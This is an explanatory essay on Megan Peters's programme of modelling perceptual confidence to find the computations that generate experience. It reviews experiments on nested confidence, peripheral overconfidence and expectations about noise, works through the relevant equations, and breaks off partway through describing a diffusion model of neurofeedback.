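# Megan A. K. Peters on the canonical computations that generate phenomenal experience

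## Peters's question and its premises

Phenomenal experience is what it is like for a subject to see, feel or think something. The cognitive neuroscientist Megan A. K. Peters gave brightness, colour, pain and clarity of vision as examples when she announced a talk on the subject in UC Irvine's *The Computations and Neural Correlates of Subjective Perceptual Experiences* (2019). Neuroscientists know a good deal about how brains extract information from light and sound and use it to guide action. They know much less about why any of that processing comes with an experience, and they disagree about how to find out. Peters has suggested starting with metacognition, a system's monitoring and evaluation of its own processing. Peters (2021) made the case in a preprint, *Towards characterizing the canonical computations generating phenomenal experience*, which the journal *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral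 Reviews* published in 2022.

Peters came to the problem through her doctoral work on perception at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she modelled how the brain combines sight with touch and the sense of the body's position. Nobody senses weight directly, for example, so the brain judges heaviness by combining signals from the hand and arm with expectations based on how the object looks. But she came to feel that modelling the world was not the same as being aware of it. A self-driving car or a robot vacuum cleaner also combines signals from several sensors and navigates. Yet "There's nobody home," as she puts it in Stories of WiN's 2026 profile, *Dr. Megan Peters*. She took up metacognition as a postdoctoral researcher at UCLA, then ran a laboratory at UC Riverside and, from 2020, at UC Irvine. Her post at Irvine ran until July 2026, with a move to University College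 London to follow.

### A place to start

Computational neuroscientists can explain why visual illusions occur, and they have ideas about which brain areas carry noisy information in probabilistic form. In the abstract of her talk *Can subjective experience be quantified?*, Peters (2020) observed that the tools of computational neuroscience had not yet captured the qualitative side of perception. She proposed applying them to metacognition. People feel more or less sure of what they have just seen, and they can report how sure they are. A model of how that feeling arises would describe at least one process that produces an experience, and it might help researchers understand others. The 2022 paper supports this choice with five properties of perceptual metacognition, including its link to observable behaviour.

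Peters describes the modelling as an "early step" towards characterizing the process that constructs experience, although the paper's title could suggest that the computations have already been found. In *BI 073 Megan Peters* (2020), an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired from the June before the talk, she said that metacognition may be necessary for consciousness, at least in humans. She would never argue that it is sufficient, because nobody knows what the rest of the process looks like. She also did not expect anyone to soon solve the "hard problem" of why physical processing comes with experience at all.

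Peters also said in that interview that she could probably build something like metacognition into her own Roomba. The robot vacuum would check whether it had enough information to tell if the thing ahead was a staircase, but it would still have no experience. So she does not think that adding metacognition is enough to give a robot experience. She would agree with critics that a theory of confidence leaves the redness of red unexplained. Any disagreement would be about strategy, specifically whether confidence is close enough to the rest of experience for this early step to be useful.

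### The vocabulary, with a tilted patch

A common laboratory task illustrates these terms. A small patch of blurry stripes, called a Gabor patch, appears briefly on a screen, faint enough to be hard to see. The viewer says whether the stripes leaned left or right, then rates how sure they are of that answer, say from 1 to 4.

While the patch is visible, the viewer's visual system forms an internal state that stands for the tilt, something like "ten degrees to the right". This is a first-order representation because it is about the world. The brain may also form a state that stands for how noisy the tilt signal is. That state is a higher-order representation because it is about the signal, and only indirectly about the stripes. Azimi Asrari and Peters (2025), in *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance*,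 mention two other things a higher-order representation could be about: a signal's strength and its source (roughly, whether it came from the screen or from the viewer's imagination). A state is higher-order because of what it is about, not because it is sophisticated. Switching between tasks is a fairly advanced ability, but the brain states behind it need not be about the person's own representations.

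Perceptual metacognition is the evaluation of one's own perception. It produces confidence, the judgement or feeling that "right" was the correct answer. The task involves two phenomenal experiences, since there is something it is like to see faint stripes and something it is like to feel unsure about them. The confidence rating bears most directly on the feeling of being unsure. Using it to draw conclusions about how the stripes look requires a further argument. Higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a state is conscious because the system represents it in a suitable way, are one attempt to supply that argument.

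The noise in a signal is easy to confuse with a representation of that noise. Van Bergen and colleagues developed a way to estimate, from scans of visual cortex, how much uncertainty about a patch's tilt the brain activity carries at a given moment. People's answers varied more when the estimate was high, and the researchers concluded that people monitor their own uncertainty. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) question this inference in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, because a noisier signal should make answers more variable even in a viewer who has no access to the noise. The scans therefore measure first-order uncertainty, and whether the brain also represents that uncertainty is a separate question.

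A confidence rating alone does not settle the question either. A viewer might press 1 simply because the patch looked pale and they had misjudged pale patches before. That judgement is based on a fact about the stimulus and requires no higher-order representation of the tilt signal.

This is part of the reason why Peters and Azimi Asrari ask so much of an explanation of confidence. If a rating is a readout of a higher-order representation, then a complete account has to describe four things. For the patch, they would be:

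- the inputs, such as the current tilt signal and perhaps an expectation about how noisy such signals usually are;
- the function that operates on those inputs;
- the dimensions of the representation that results, which might be noise alone or might include strength and source;
- the decision policy, meaning the rule by which the viewer ends up pressing 3 and not 2.

They write, crediting the point to the 2022 paper, that nearly all research on perceptual metacognition and consciousness has dealt with the function and more or less taken the rest for granted. Their proposal identifies these neglected parts of the process and leaves it to experiments to fill them in.

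### What makes a computation canonical

A canonical computation is an operation that recurs in the same form at different levels of processing and in different implementations. The standard example in neuroscience is divisive normalization. Researchers first proposed it to account for cells in the primary visual cortex, whose responses do not simply grow in proportion to their input. The idea is that each neuron's response depends on how strongly the stimulus drives that neuron, divided by how strongly it drives the whole surrounding group. With the symbols slightly changed, a common version from *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* (2025) reads:

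$$R_i = \gamma\,\frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^{n} + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

$R_i$ is the response of neuron $i$, and $D_i$ is its drive, a weighted sum of the sensory input. The exponent $n$ exaggerates the difference between strong and weak drives. It is typically about 2 in the primary visual cortex, according to *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*. The sum in the denominator runs over every neuron in the group, including neuron $i$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the ceiling on the response. The constant $\sigma$, called the semi-saturation constant, sets how much drive is needed for a sizeable response. A neuron alone in its group reaches half its ceiling when its drive equals $\sigma$.

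Some made-up numbers show what the division does. Take two neurons, one that responds best to stripes leaning right and one that responds best to stripes leaning left, and let $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and $n = 2$. A patch that leans right drives them at 3 and 1. The denominator is $1 + 9 + 1 = 11$, so the responses are 9/11 and 1/11, or about 0.82 and 0.09. Double the contrast of the patch, so that the drives become 6 and 2, and the responses barely move, to 0.88 and 0.10. Make the patch very faint, with drives of 0.3 and 0.1, and the responses drop to about 0.08 and 0.01. In all three cases the right-leaning neuron responds nine times as strongly as the other, so the information about tilt survives large changes in contrast. (With the faint patch, though, both responses are so small that a little random noise could swamp the difference. That is just where a well-calibrated viewer ought to lose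 confidence.)

The same operation also appears well outside the visual cortex. The *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory* paper lists smell, hearing, attention, working memory and decision-making among the areas where researchers have applied it. The equation doesn't specify how neurons do the division, and several mechanisms could produce the same relation between input and output. The operation is canonical because the same description applies across different levels and mechanisms.

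Peters hopes that studying metacognition will reveal canonical computations because metacognition is recursive. A viewer can be confident about the tilt, then judge how good that confidence rating was, and in principle go on from there. If the same operation does the evaluating each time, researchers could identify it at the level where they have the best data and then look for it at other levels. Peters writes only that "we might discover" such computations. Divisive normalization illustrates the form such a discovery could take, but it is not a candidate for the source of experience. Her hope should also be tempered a little, because physiologists can test the normalization equation against recorded firing rates, while researchers studying experience cannot record it that way and have to rely on what people report.

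### Three premises about computation

People with quite different beliefs about minds and computers could endorse this programme, so it helps to distinguish three premises, each stronger than the last.

The least demanding premise is that researchers can model the processes behind experience computationally. *Apophatic science*, a paper on modelling in consciousness research, uses the name "methodological computationalism" for the practice of building models of phenomena that bear on consciousness, comparing them with data, and improving them. Researchers can do this without believing that experience *is* a computation, just as meteorologists can simulate a storm without believing that storms are computations. Validating the models is difficult because experience is subjective, while scientific data have to be open to everyone. Modellers therefore need some way to make sure that their model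 targets consciousness and not something that merely tends to accompany it.

A bolder premise is that experience has computational correlates, computations that go along with it, and that different implementations may share them. Wiese and Friston, who study consciousness using a general theory of the brain called the free energy principle, define such correlates in terms of the probabilities that neural states encode. They treat explaining consciousness as a further goal, and they want the explanation to allow for systems that carry out these computations without being conscious. In the tilt task, a correlate might be a certain estimate of noise that the brain forms whenever a viewer feels unsure. Finding it would be a real advance, but it would not show whether a machine that computed the same estimate felt unsure, or felt anything.

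Computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material, would close that gap. Butlin (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Consciousness and AI*, contrasts it with biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. If Peters found the full set of computations that generate experience in humans, a functionalist would say that they would generate it anywhere they ran, while a biological naturalist would say that Peters had described something important that living brains do.

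In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Peters recommends computational models of metacognition, says that they can help in the study of the "neural and computational correlates" of experience, and suggests that the computations might be the same across levels and implementations. She does not add the functionalist claim that experience would occur wherever those computations did.

Some of her wording implies more than correlation. The computations in her title are "generating" experience, which a mere correlate need not do. But a biological naturalist could accept that word if the claim is limited to brains, since these computations might generate experience when living neurons carry them out but not when a chip does.

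Peters said in the Brain Inspired interview that she did not think there was anything fundamentally special about biology in creating consciousness. She saw no obstacle in principle to experience in a sufficiently complex artificial being, though she thought in 2020 that such a being was a long way off. She expected sensory inputs to matter, because a system cut off from the world would not need to distinguish external signals from those it generated itself. These opinions lean towards functionalism, but the case for starting with metacognition does not depend on them. A biological naturalist could run the experiments and accept the resulting models while expecting no experience from the same models in software, but would still need some reason to think that metacognition has more to do with experience than other things the brain computes.

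## Why Peters starts from metacognition

Confidence needs some defending as a starting point, because a vague sense of being right is a much less vivid example of experience than colour or pain. Peters defends it in the 2022 paper by citing five properties of perceptual metacognition. She calls them "unique", which is too strong for some, but together they make a reasonable case that confidence is easier to study than other experiences. It is harder to say whether findings about confidence carry over to those other experiences.

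### A feeling about one's own processing

The first property is that metacognition leads to experiences, such as the feeling of confidence. In *Metacognitive Feelings*, Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) group confidence with familiarity and the tip-of-the-tongue experience as feelings about one's own mental processes. Researchers can vary confidence while holding much else constant. In an interview with Yao (2022), *Metacognition Offers Path to Understanding Consciousness*, Peters said that people can identify stimuli equally accurately and still differ in how certain they feel, and that this range of certainty is where subjective experience comes in.

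The weak point is that computing confidence and feeling it might be different things, as with the Roomba that checks its own information and feels nothing. On Fernández Velasco and Loev's account, the brain uses changes in the viscera to predict how well a mental process is going. If they are right, what it feels like to be sure depends partly on the body, and a model of that feeling might explain little about why stripes look the way they do.

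The second property of metacognition that Peters identifies is that it is "about" internal representations, which she describes as formalizing introspection. Introspection is vague, but a researcher can write a function that takes a tilt signal and returns an estimate of how good that signal is. Her lab still studies higher-order representations of this kind, according to the abstract of her 2025 talk, *Reverse-engineering subjective experience with cognitive & computational neuroscience*.

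But the viewer who presses 1 because the patch looked pale is not evaluating anything internal, and even real self-monitoring can happen without an experience. For example, the brain corrects a reaching arm by checking its own motor signals, and people seem to feel very little of that.

### Confidence about confidence

The third property, recursion, is why Peters hopes to find canonical computations. Confidence is itself an internal state, so the operation that produces confidence from the tilt signal could also take that confidence as input and produce confidence about confidence.

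The word "could" leaves a gap in the argument, because repeating a task on its own output doesn't require the same mechanism each time. For example, a company might check its accounts with software, then have a human auditor check the software.

If the brain reuses one operation, a single model with the same settings should account for ratings at every level. Anything that disturbs one level, such as magnetic stimulation of the brain, should disturb the others in a similar way. The idea would be hard to defend if each level needed its own kind of model, or if some brain injury impaired people's confidence about their confidence but left their ordinary confidence intact.

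In *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022) tested how many levels of nested confidence judgments people can make. Their 12 observers, including three of the researchers, judged which of two striped patches had the broader stripes and were right 78% of the time on average. After each answer, they rated their confidence as high or low. After every second trial, they chose which of their last two ratings better reflected how they had done. Finally, they rated their confidence in that choice as high or low, giving a measure of confidence about confidence about confidence.

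Observers did better than chance at every level. They also did more than choose the trial on which they had felt surest, because on average they preferred a low rating to a high one on 34% of trials. A low rating can be the better one when an observer is more certain of having guessed on one trial than of having been right on the other. Observers tended to do worse at the higher levels than an ideal observer working from the same perceptual signal. Even the ideal observer has less information to use at each higher level, and at the next level up, it would take as many as 8,000 trials to tell it from an observer answering at random.

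A follow-up experiment bears more directly on whether the brain reuses the operation. Ten of the observers came back, and this time they chose between two trials first and rated that choice afterwards. Recht and colleagues found that the noise in people's judgements varied with the type of question rather than the level. The noise estimated from choosing and rating in the first experiment predicted choosing and rating in the new one, although both had moved down a level. We would expect this if similar machinery does the evaluating at each level.

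Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, compared the levels in another way. They showed 36 people two squares, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and asked which had more. For 400 trials participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4. For another 400 they rated their confidence as high or low, then said whether they were certain of that rating. The researchers measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, given how well the person does the task. A score of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the decision. Efficiency was 0.96 when people were certain of their rating and 0.46 when they were not.

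Zheng and colleagues then recoded the four-point ratings as if they were answers to two questions, treating 1 and 4 as certain and 2 and 3 as uncertain. The scores were almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.45. The extra judgement also added no detectable noise, and they concluded that a single system for both judgements was the simplest explanation.

Participants might have treated the two questions as one four-point scale, but Zheng and colleagues found that the match was no closer among people who had used the four-point scale first. The wording of the second question may still have been enough to produce the match. After a high rating, it asked whether people were "absolutely confident" or just had a strong feeling that they were right. They could have answered by consulting their confidence a little more closely, without evaluating the rating. The choices between ratings in the experiment by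 Recht and colleagues are harder to explain this way.

Both studies also leave out perception, the bottom of the hierarchy. They compare confidence with confidence about confidence, but an account of experience in general would have to include seeing. The step from seeing to confidence may need a different computation. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017), Fleming and Daw argue that the information behind a decision often differs from the information behind confidence in it. When the two differ, a person has to infer what caused their own decision, much as they would judge somebody else's. Perceiving a tilted line doesn't obviously involve that kind of inference. So there is fairly good evidence that people reuse a computation within metacognition, but little evidence so far that perception uses it too.

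### What a bet can show

Peters's fourth property is that metacognition is also anchored to observable behaviour. An experimenter can check whether people are more often right when they feel sure, but nobody can check whether red looks the same to two people.

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) used this to study unconscious perception. Many researchers think people can identify a faint stimulus better than chance while unaware of it. When Peters and Lau informally surveyed 87 people, 94% said they believed in subliminal perception, but 64% did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated it. One reason for doubt is that "I didn't see it" may only mean that the stimulus fell below the person's standard for saying "seen".

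Their experiment avoided that standard by having people compare two of their own decisions. Each trial had two intervals. In one, a tilted patch appeared for 33 to 40 milliseconds, with three bursts of visual noise before it and three after to make it hard to see. The other interval had the noise but no patch. Observers judged the tilt in both and bet on the judgement they felt surer of. If they could perceive tilt without any awareness, they would judge the real patch correctly more than half the time but bet on that judgement only half the time, because it would feel the same as guessing when there was no patch.

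Nine observers each completed 2,600 trials, believing that both intervals contained a patch. As soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the real patch more often than chance. The results were very similar when three of them repeated the experiment knowing that one interval was blank and receiving feedback on their bets.

They did seem to fall a little short. At the contrast where they judged the tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the real patch only about 69% of the time. Peters and Lau compared this with a simulated ideal observer, which receives a noisy sample from each interval and calculates how probable each tilt is given that sample. It picks the more probable tilt in each interval, then bets on the interval where its pick is more likely to be correct. It falls short in the same way because its bet is affected by noise in both intervals, rather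 than just one as in the tilt judgement. Sometimes the noise makes the blank look more convincingly tilted than the patch.

The ideal observer accounted for about 57% of the variance in people's data. Peters and Lau also simulated observers with less and less insight by adding noise to the bets. The fit fell only to about 54% at the highest noise level they tried, so the model comparison is weaker evidence than people's bets.

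They concluded that someone who performs above chance is probably having a conscious experience, though they did not rule out subtler effects, such as a hidden word speeding up a later response. That conclusion depends on their definition of awareness as the ability to tell by introspection whether a judgement was about something or nothing. The ideal observer, which is a piece of code, meets that standard at least as well as any person. Behaviour can therefore show how good a confidence judgement is, but not whether the judgement comes with a feeling.

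### Separating confidence from performance

People answer correctly more often when a patch is bright than when it is faint, and they are also more confident and probably experience it more clearly. If a brain area responds more to the bright patch, its activity could be related to accuracy, confidence or experience. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* points out that even a simple comparison of "seen" and "unseen" trials also picks up what the brain does after perception, such as holding the stimulus in memory for the report. Researchers who want to isolate the subjective side therefore look for conditions in which people perform equally well but report different experiences.

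Maniscalco, Graham Castaneda and colleagues (2025) argue in *The relative psychometric function* that matching performance at a single level is not enough. Two conditions may look matched only because the experiment was too small to detect a difference. The effect on confidence can also change in size, or even direction, depending on the level at which researchers match performance. Peters co-wrote the paper, which presents the method as building on her 2022 proposal.

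The method plots subjective reports against performance over the whole range. Let $x$ be the strength of the stimulus, $P_1$ a measure of performance such as the percentage of correct answers, and $P_2$ a subjective report such as average confidence. Then

$$P_1 = F_1(x), \qquad P_2 = F_2(x), \qquad P_2 = F_2\big(F_1^{-1}(P_1)\big)$$

The last equation is the relative psychometric function. It takes a level of performance, finds the stimulus strength that produces it, and returns the confidence at that strength. It goes through $x$ because the experimenter sets $x$ and knows it exactly. Performance and confidence are both noisy measurements, and fitting a curve directly between two noisy measurements is statistically difficult.

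Suppose a viewer has to detect dots drifting in the same direction (the numbers here are invented). With sparse dots, 40% of them have to move together for the viewer to be right 75% of the time, and average confidence is then 2.2 out of 4. With dense dots, 30% is enough for the same performance, and average confidence is 2.6. So at 75% correct, the higher density adds 0.4 to confidence. Repeating the comparison at every level of performance that both displays can produce gives two curves of confidence against performance, one for each density. The average gap between them is the effect of density on confidence beyond its effect on performance.

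Maniscalco and colleagues ran an experiment like this with 21 people, seven strengths of motion and three densities. When density varied unpredictably from trial to trial, people were more confident with denser displays at the same level of performance. This gap widened as performance improved, so a researcher who had matched performance only at a low level could have missed it. When density stayed constant within a block, it made no apparent difference to confidence. The data are a bit thin, with 36 trials per combination when good practice is at least 100. In one of the two analyses of confidence, the difference between mixed and constant blocks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

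The fifth property is that the computations behind confidence are hidden and depend on the level of processing below them. This seems to make them harder to study, and Peters concludes that researchers need models sensitive enough to detect a change in metacognition and specific enough not to confuse it with a change in perception. But the dependence helps by limiting what modellers can assume, because a model of confidence has to start from a perceptual signal that also explains which answers the viewer gets right. Having to reproduce the whole curve in several conditions constrains them further.

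Even so, it is often hard to tell the candidates apart from the data. Recht and colleagues compared three accounts of how noise builds up from one level of confidence to the next. On a standard score where lower is better, their preferred account averaged 1,859 and the other two averaged 1,856 and 1,859. They preferred it because a different statistic modestly favoured it.

### From feeling sure to seeing red

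If all five properties hold, confidence is a convenient experience to study. But researchers can learn about experience in general from it only if the process behind confidence overlaps with whatever makes things look, sound and hurt as they do.

One reason for doubt is that confidence doesn't always match awareness. A viewer who knows that most patches lean right may feel sure of "right" after seeing almost nothing. Someone else can see a page of unfamiliar script clearly and have no confidence about what it says. Peters and Lau considered a version of this objection, in which their observers based their bets on a non-visual hunch. They count such a hunch as conscious so long as it tracks what the visual system is doing, so their reply depends largely on how they define consciousness. But they also ran a control study in which people chose the interval that looked more *visible*, and the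 results followed the same pattern. That is better evidence, although with patches this faint there is little to experience beyond whether something was there.

The relative psychometric function offers a more direct test because it works for ratings of clarity or vividness as well as confidence. Researchers could repeat the dot experiment and ask how clear the motion looked. If density raised clarity and confidence ratings in similar ways, a shared process would look more likely. If it raised only confidence ratings, researchers probably couldn't learn much about how the dots looked from a model of confidence.

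Another objection is that the reports may be misleading. Some people press 4 readily and others hardly ever do, whatever they feel. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson also argued in 1977 that an accurate report about one's own mind is not enough to show introspective access, because people can get the right answer by observing themselves and applying everyday theories about how minds work. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a 2025 paper on training introspection, accepts this point and adds that such inference is difficult to rule out completely. The same problem applies to confidence, because people use their own response times as a cue to whether they were right, and an onlooker who timed them could make the same inference.

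Peters can reply that unreliable reports may still show systematic patterns, and her experiments rely on this. Visual illusions are errors, and researchers have learned a lot about vision from them because people make the same errors under the same conditions. If denser dots regularly make people more confident than their performance warrants, a model has to explain why. This is a good answer to the complaint that reports are noisy, but a weaker answer to the complaint that they are biased, because a bias can be systematic too. Dense dots might make people feel surer or just make them readier to press a higher number, and either could produce the same curve. Asking people to bet on one of two intervals removes much of that ambiguity, but it only shows which of the two judgements they felt surer about.

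The hardest objection for Peters is that confidence concerns how sure someone is of seeing red, and leaves out what red is like. One possible answer uses the idea of a quality space, in which each experience has a position given by its similarity to other experiences. Red is closer to orange than to green, for instance. On this view, what red is like depends on its position among the other colours, which researchers can map by asking people to judge similarities. Fleming and Shea (2024) point to evidence that stimuli which seem similar to people also produce similar patterns of brain activity. For example, patterns along the underside of the temporal lobe track similarities in colour and shape. Fleming and Shea also consider how computational theories of consciousness could accommodate this.

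The idea suggests a way for Peters's programme to move from explaining confidence to explaining the experience of colour. A higher-order representation might include where a first-order state sits in the quality space as well as how noisy it is. This metacognition would have to be much richer than the kind researchers usually measure, since a rating from 1 to 4 has one dimension and even a simple colour space has three. A quality space also cannot show by itself that there is any experience. A paint shop's colour-matching machine stores which shades are close to which, but presumably it has no experience of red. Similarity might explain why red looks more like orange than like green to someone who already has experiences, but the higher-order part of the theory would still have to explain why they have any.

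## The steps from sensory signal to felt confidence

Suppose a viewer usually rates their confidence about the tilt of a faint patch as 2, then starts rating it 3 without judging the tilt any better. Any of the four parts of the process could be responsible. The brain might have started with a lower estimate of the noise (an input) or combined the same inputs by a different rule (the function). The higher-order representation might include something besides noise, such as the strength of the signal (the representation's dimensions). Or the viewer might have become more willing to press 3 (the decision policy).

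Researchers who study only the function usually assume that its input is the evidence in the stimulus. If the brain also uses other inputs, they may attribute an error to the function when it arose before the function was applied.

### Evidence for and against a choice

Peters has also studied the function. In *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017) recorded from electrodes implanted in six people with epilepsy. The patients looked at degraded pictures of faces and houses, and used a single button press to report both which they had seen and whether their confidence was high or low. They identified the pictures correctly 81% of the time.

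The researchers trained software to predict these answers from the recordings. For at least half of the patients, it could predict "face" or "house" from 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but confidence only from 450 milliseconds. Electrodes at the back of the brain were especially useful for predicting the decision, while information about confidence was more spread out. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* (Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart, 2021) also reports a distinct signal for confidence, recorded with electrodes on the scalp. Participants in that study tended to settle on an answer early but kept monitoring the evidence.

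Peters and colleagues then measured how strongly each patient's brain activity favoured "face" and how strongly it favoured "house" on each trial. They wanted to know whether confidence depends on the balance between the two or only on the evidence for the chosen answer. Suppose one picture produces 5 units of face evidence and 3 of house evidence, and another produces 3 and 1. The difference is 2 both times, so someone who uses the balance should feel equally sure about both pictures, while someone who uses only the evidence for "face" will feel surer about the first.

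The balance of evidence predicted patients' decisions much better than the evidence for the chosen answer alone. For confidence, the researchers detected no difference between the two measures (p = 0.53). Data from six patients may have been too noisy to show one, so Peters and colleagues calculated how well they could expect to predict confidence if it reflected the chance of being right. Their predictions of confidence fell short of that level, although their predictions of accuracy reached the corresponding limit. The brain apparently had the evidence against the choice but made little use of it for confidence. When they compared the two rules directly, the one that ignores this evidence did better in 72.8% of cases, a fairly modest lead given that 50% would be a tie.

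Behavioural experiments also support the idea. Koizumi and colleagues overlaid left- and right-tilted stripes and asked people which had the higher contrast. People were more confident when both sets of stripes had high contrast, although they were no more accurate. Rahnev's 2026 review, *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, concludes that most studies of this kind found the same effect, but a few found the opposite, some of them using arrays of coloured patches. People may therefore often, but not always, neglect the evidence against their choice.

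*Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* proposes how neurons could produce this neglect. Neurons that favour "house" inhibit some "face" neurons more than others. Decisions could rely on the strongly inhibited neurons, whose activity reflects the balance of evidence between the two options, while confidence relies on the weakly inhibited ones, whose activity mostly reflects the evidence for "face". Recordings from monkeys give preliminary support to the prediction that neurons involved in decisions differ in how strongly they are inhibited. If the proposal is right, a variant of divisive normalization helps produce confidence.

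### Expectations about noise

The inputs to confidence might include what the brain has learned to expect of its own signals. People have the impression of a rich scene across their whole field of view, for instance, even though vision is much coarser at the edges than in the centre. Overconfidence in peripheral vision might be part of the reason. In 2022 Winter and Peters tested whether wrong expectations about noise could explain this overconfidence. Peters and Azimi Asrari report that simple errors in these expectations were enough to make confidence diverge from accuracy, and could also explain how attention changes the effect.

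In *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025) report that a model with accurate expectations about noise in central and peripheral vision showed no bias, but a model that was wrong about the shape of the noise distribution could reproduce the extra confidence in the periphery. *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions* (2014) had similarly found that people were more confident about less reliable stimuli because they weren't sensitive enough to how much the stimuli varied.

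But people may not generally be overconfident in the periphery. Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021), in *Underconfidence in peripheral vision*, showed 15 students one tilted patch where they were looking and another 30 degrees to the right. The students judged both tilts, then chose the judgement that was more likely to be correct. They chose each equally often only when their peripheral judgements were considerably more accurate, which means they were underconfident in the periphery. The bias persisted in another experiment with larger peripheral patches and smaller central ones, so the students were probably not just using size or contrast as a cue.

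Sharvashidze and colleagues used the same kind of choice with a task that suits peripheral vision better. Twelve people saw each photograph for 50 milliseconds, with either only the centre visible or the centre blanked out, and said whether it showed a beach, desert, forest or mountain. This time people were overconfident in the periphery. But the peripheral views had to cover a larger area to produce the same performance, and seeing more of a scene might itself make people more confident.

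Two of the three researchers worked on both studies, and the method was similar, so the task is a likely reason for the difference. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026) reach that conclusion in their review, *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* They also argue that overconfidence cannot fully explain the impression of a rich periphery, and suggest that the brain fills in missing detail from central vision and prior knowledge. Rahnev considers the dispute unsettled. He finds more agreement about a different bias, that people are more inclined to report that something is *present* in the periphery.

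One fixed mistake about peripheral noise can't easily explain why people are underconfident about tilt and overconfident about beaches. Their expectations could differ from task to task, but then the explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers measured the expectations separately or changed them on purpose.

Olawole-Scott and Yon (2023), in *Expectations About Precision Bias Metacognition and Awareness*, changed how strong people expected a signal to be. They showed 34 people clouds of moving dots and asked whether the motion was to the left or right. During training, clouds in one colour always had strong motion, with 52% of the dots moving together, and clouds in another always had weak motion, with 4%. Later, some clouds in each colour had medium motion, with 28% of the dots moving together. People said they were confident about 71% of these medium clouds in the strong-motion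 colour and 64% in the weak-motion colour. Their accuracy did not differ detectably between the two colours. A second experiment with harder clouds gave a smaller difference in confidence, 46% against 42%.

A third experiment tested whether people had simply learned that one colour went with easier decisions. In it, 62 people rated how *clear* the medium clouds looked instead of judging their direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.60 when they expected strong motion and 0.58 when they expected weak motion. The effect is small, but it matters for Peters's programme because it suggests that the same expectations affect both confidence and how a stimulus looks.

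### Combining an estimate with an expectation

Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain makes two inferences in a similar way. It first works out the most likely state of the world from a sensory signal and its prior expectations. It then works out how uncertain that conclusion is, using a current estimate of the noise and an expectation about how much noise there usually is. They write the second step as

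$$p(\text{uncertainty}_{FOR}\mid \text{estimate}_{HO}) \propto p(\text{estimate}_{HO}\mid \text{uncertainty}_{FOR})\;p(\text{uncertainty}_{FOR})$$

FOR stands for first-order representation, and HO for higher-order. The last term is the expected noise. The term before it is the probability of the brain's current estimate at each possible noise level. Multiplying the two terms gives the combined estimate on the left, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Confidence is a readout of this combined estimate.

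Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Right-leaning patches produce a signal that averages +1, and left-leaning patches produce one that averages −1. Both are equally common. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. On one trial the signal is 1, so the viewer answers "right". If the viewer assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of $s$, their confidence in that answer should be

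$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2/s^2}}$$

The term $e^{-2/s^2}$ compares how likely a left-leaning patch and a right-leaning patch are to produce a signal of 1. As $s$ grows, the two patches become harder to tell apart and confidence falls towards 0.5.

A viewer who knows the true noise, $s = 2$, should be 62% confident. One who wrongly assumes that $s = 1$ will be overconfident at 88%, and one who assumes that $s = 3$ will be underconfident at 56%. If a viewer correctly estimates the current noise at 2 but expects 1, and averages the two to get 1.5, they will be 71% confident. A full Bayesian calculation would combine two probability distributions instead of averaging two numbers.

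The viewer answers "right" in every case because the signal is positive. A wrong expectation about noise can therefore change confidence without changing accuracy, as in the experiments with coloured dots. But those experiments don't show that the brain follows this formula. The colours signalled how strong the motion would be, not how noisy it was, and Olawole-Scott and Yon explained their results with a simple weighted average of the current evidence and the expectation. Peters and Azimi Asrari allow for this kind of alternative, and suggest that even if the process isn't Bayesian, the brain needs some benchmark to tell whether its current uncertainty is large or small.

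### Learning to reach an unknown pattern

Expected noise is hard to measure because people report only the result of the whole process. Azimi Asrari and Peters tried to recover these expectations from brain scans, using a model called NERD (Noise Estimation through Reinforcement-based Diffusion). The scans came from three earlier experiments in decoded neurofeedback. Participants tried to make a disc on a screen grow. Its size depended on how closely activity in part of their brain matched a target pattern, but nobody told them what the target was. In one experiment, 12 participants had to produce the visual cortex pattern that goes with the colour red. The other two experiments had 24 and 9 participants.

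How people manage this is an open question. Azimi Asrari and Peters suggest that people learn how their own representations tend to vary, then reduce that variation until they reach the target.

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, do something comparable. Engineers add noise to an image in small steps and train the model to predict what they added. The model can then start from pure noise and work back to an image. NERD works with patterns of brain activity instead, and it also learns by trial and error from the reward that determined the size of the disc. Training reduces this quantity:

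$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R(x)]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of it, given the noisy pattern $x_t$ at step $t$. $R$ is the reward for the model's final pattern, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts.

Azimi Asrari and Peters trained one NERD model for each participant, along with a control model that had the same network. They trained the control only to maximize reward, using backpropagation, which directly adjusts a network's connections to improve its score. Both kinds of model eventually did much better than people, so the researchers stopped training each one when its patterns best matched the participant's.

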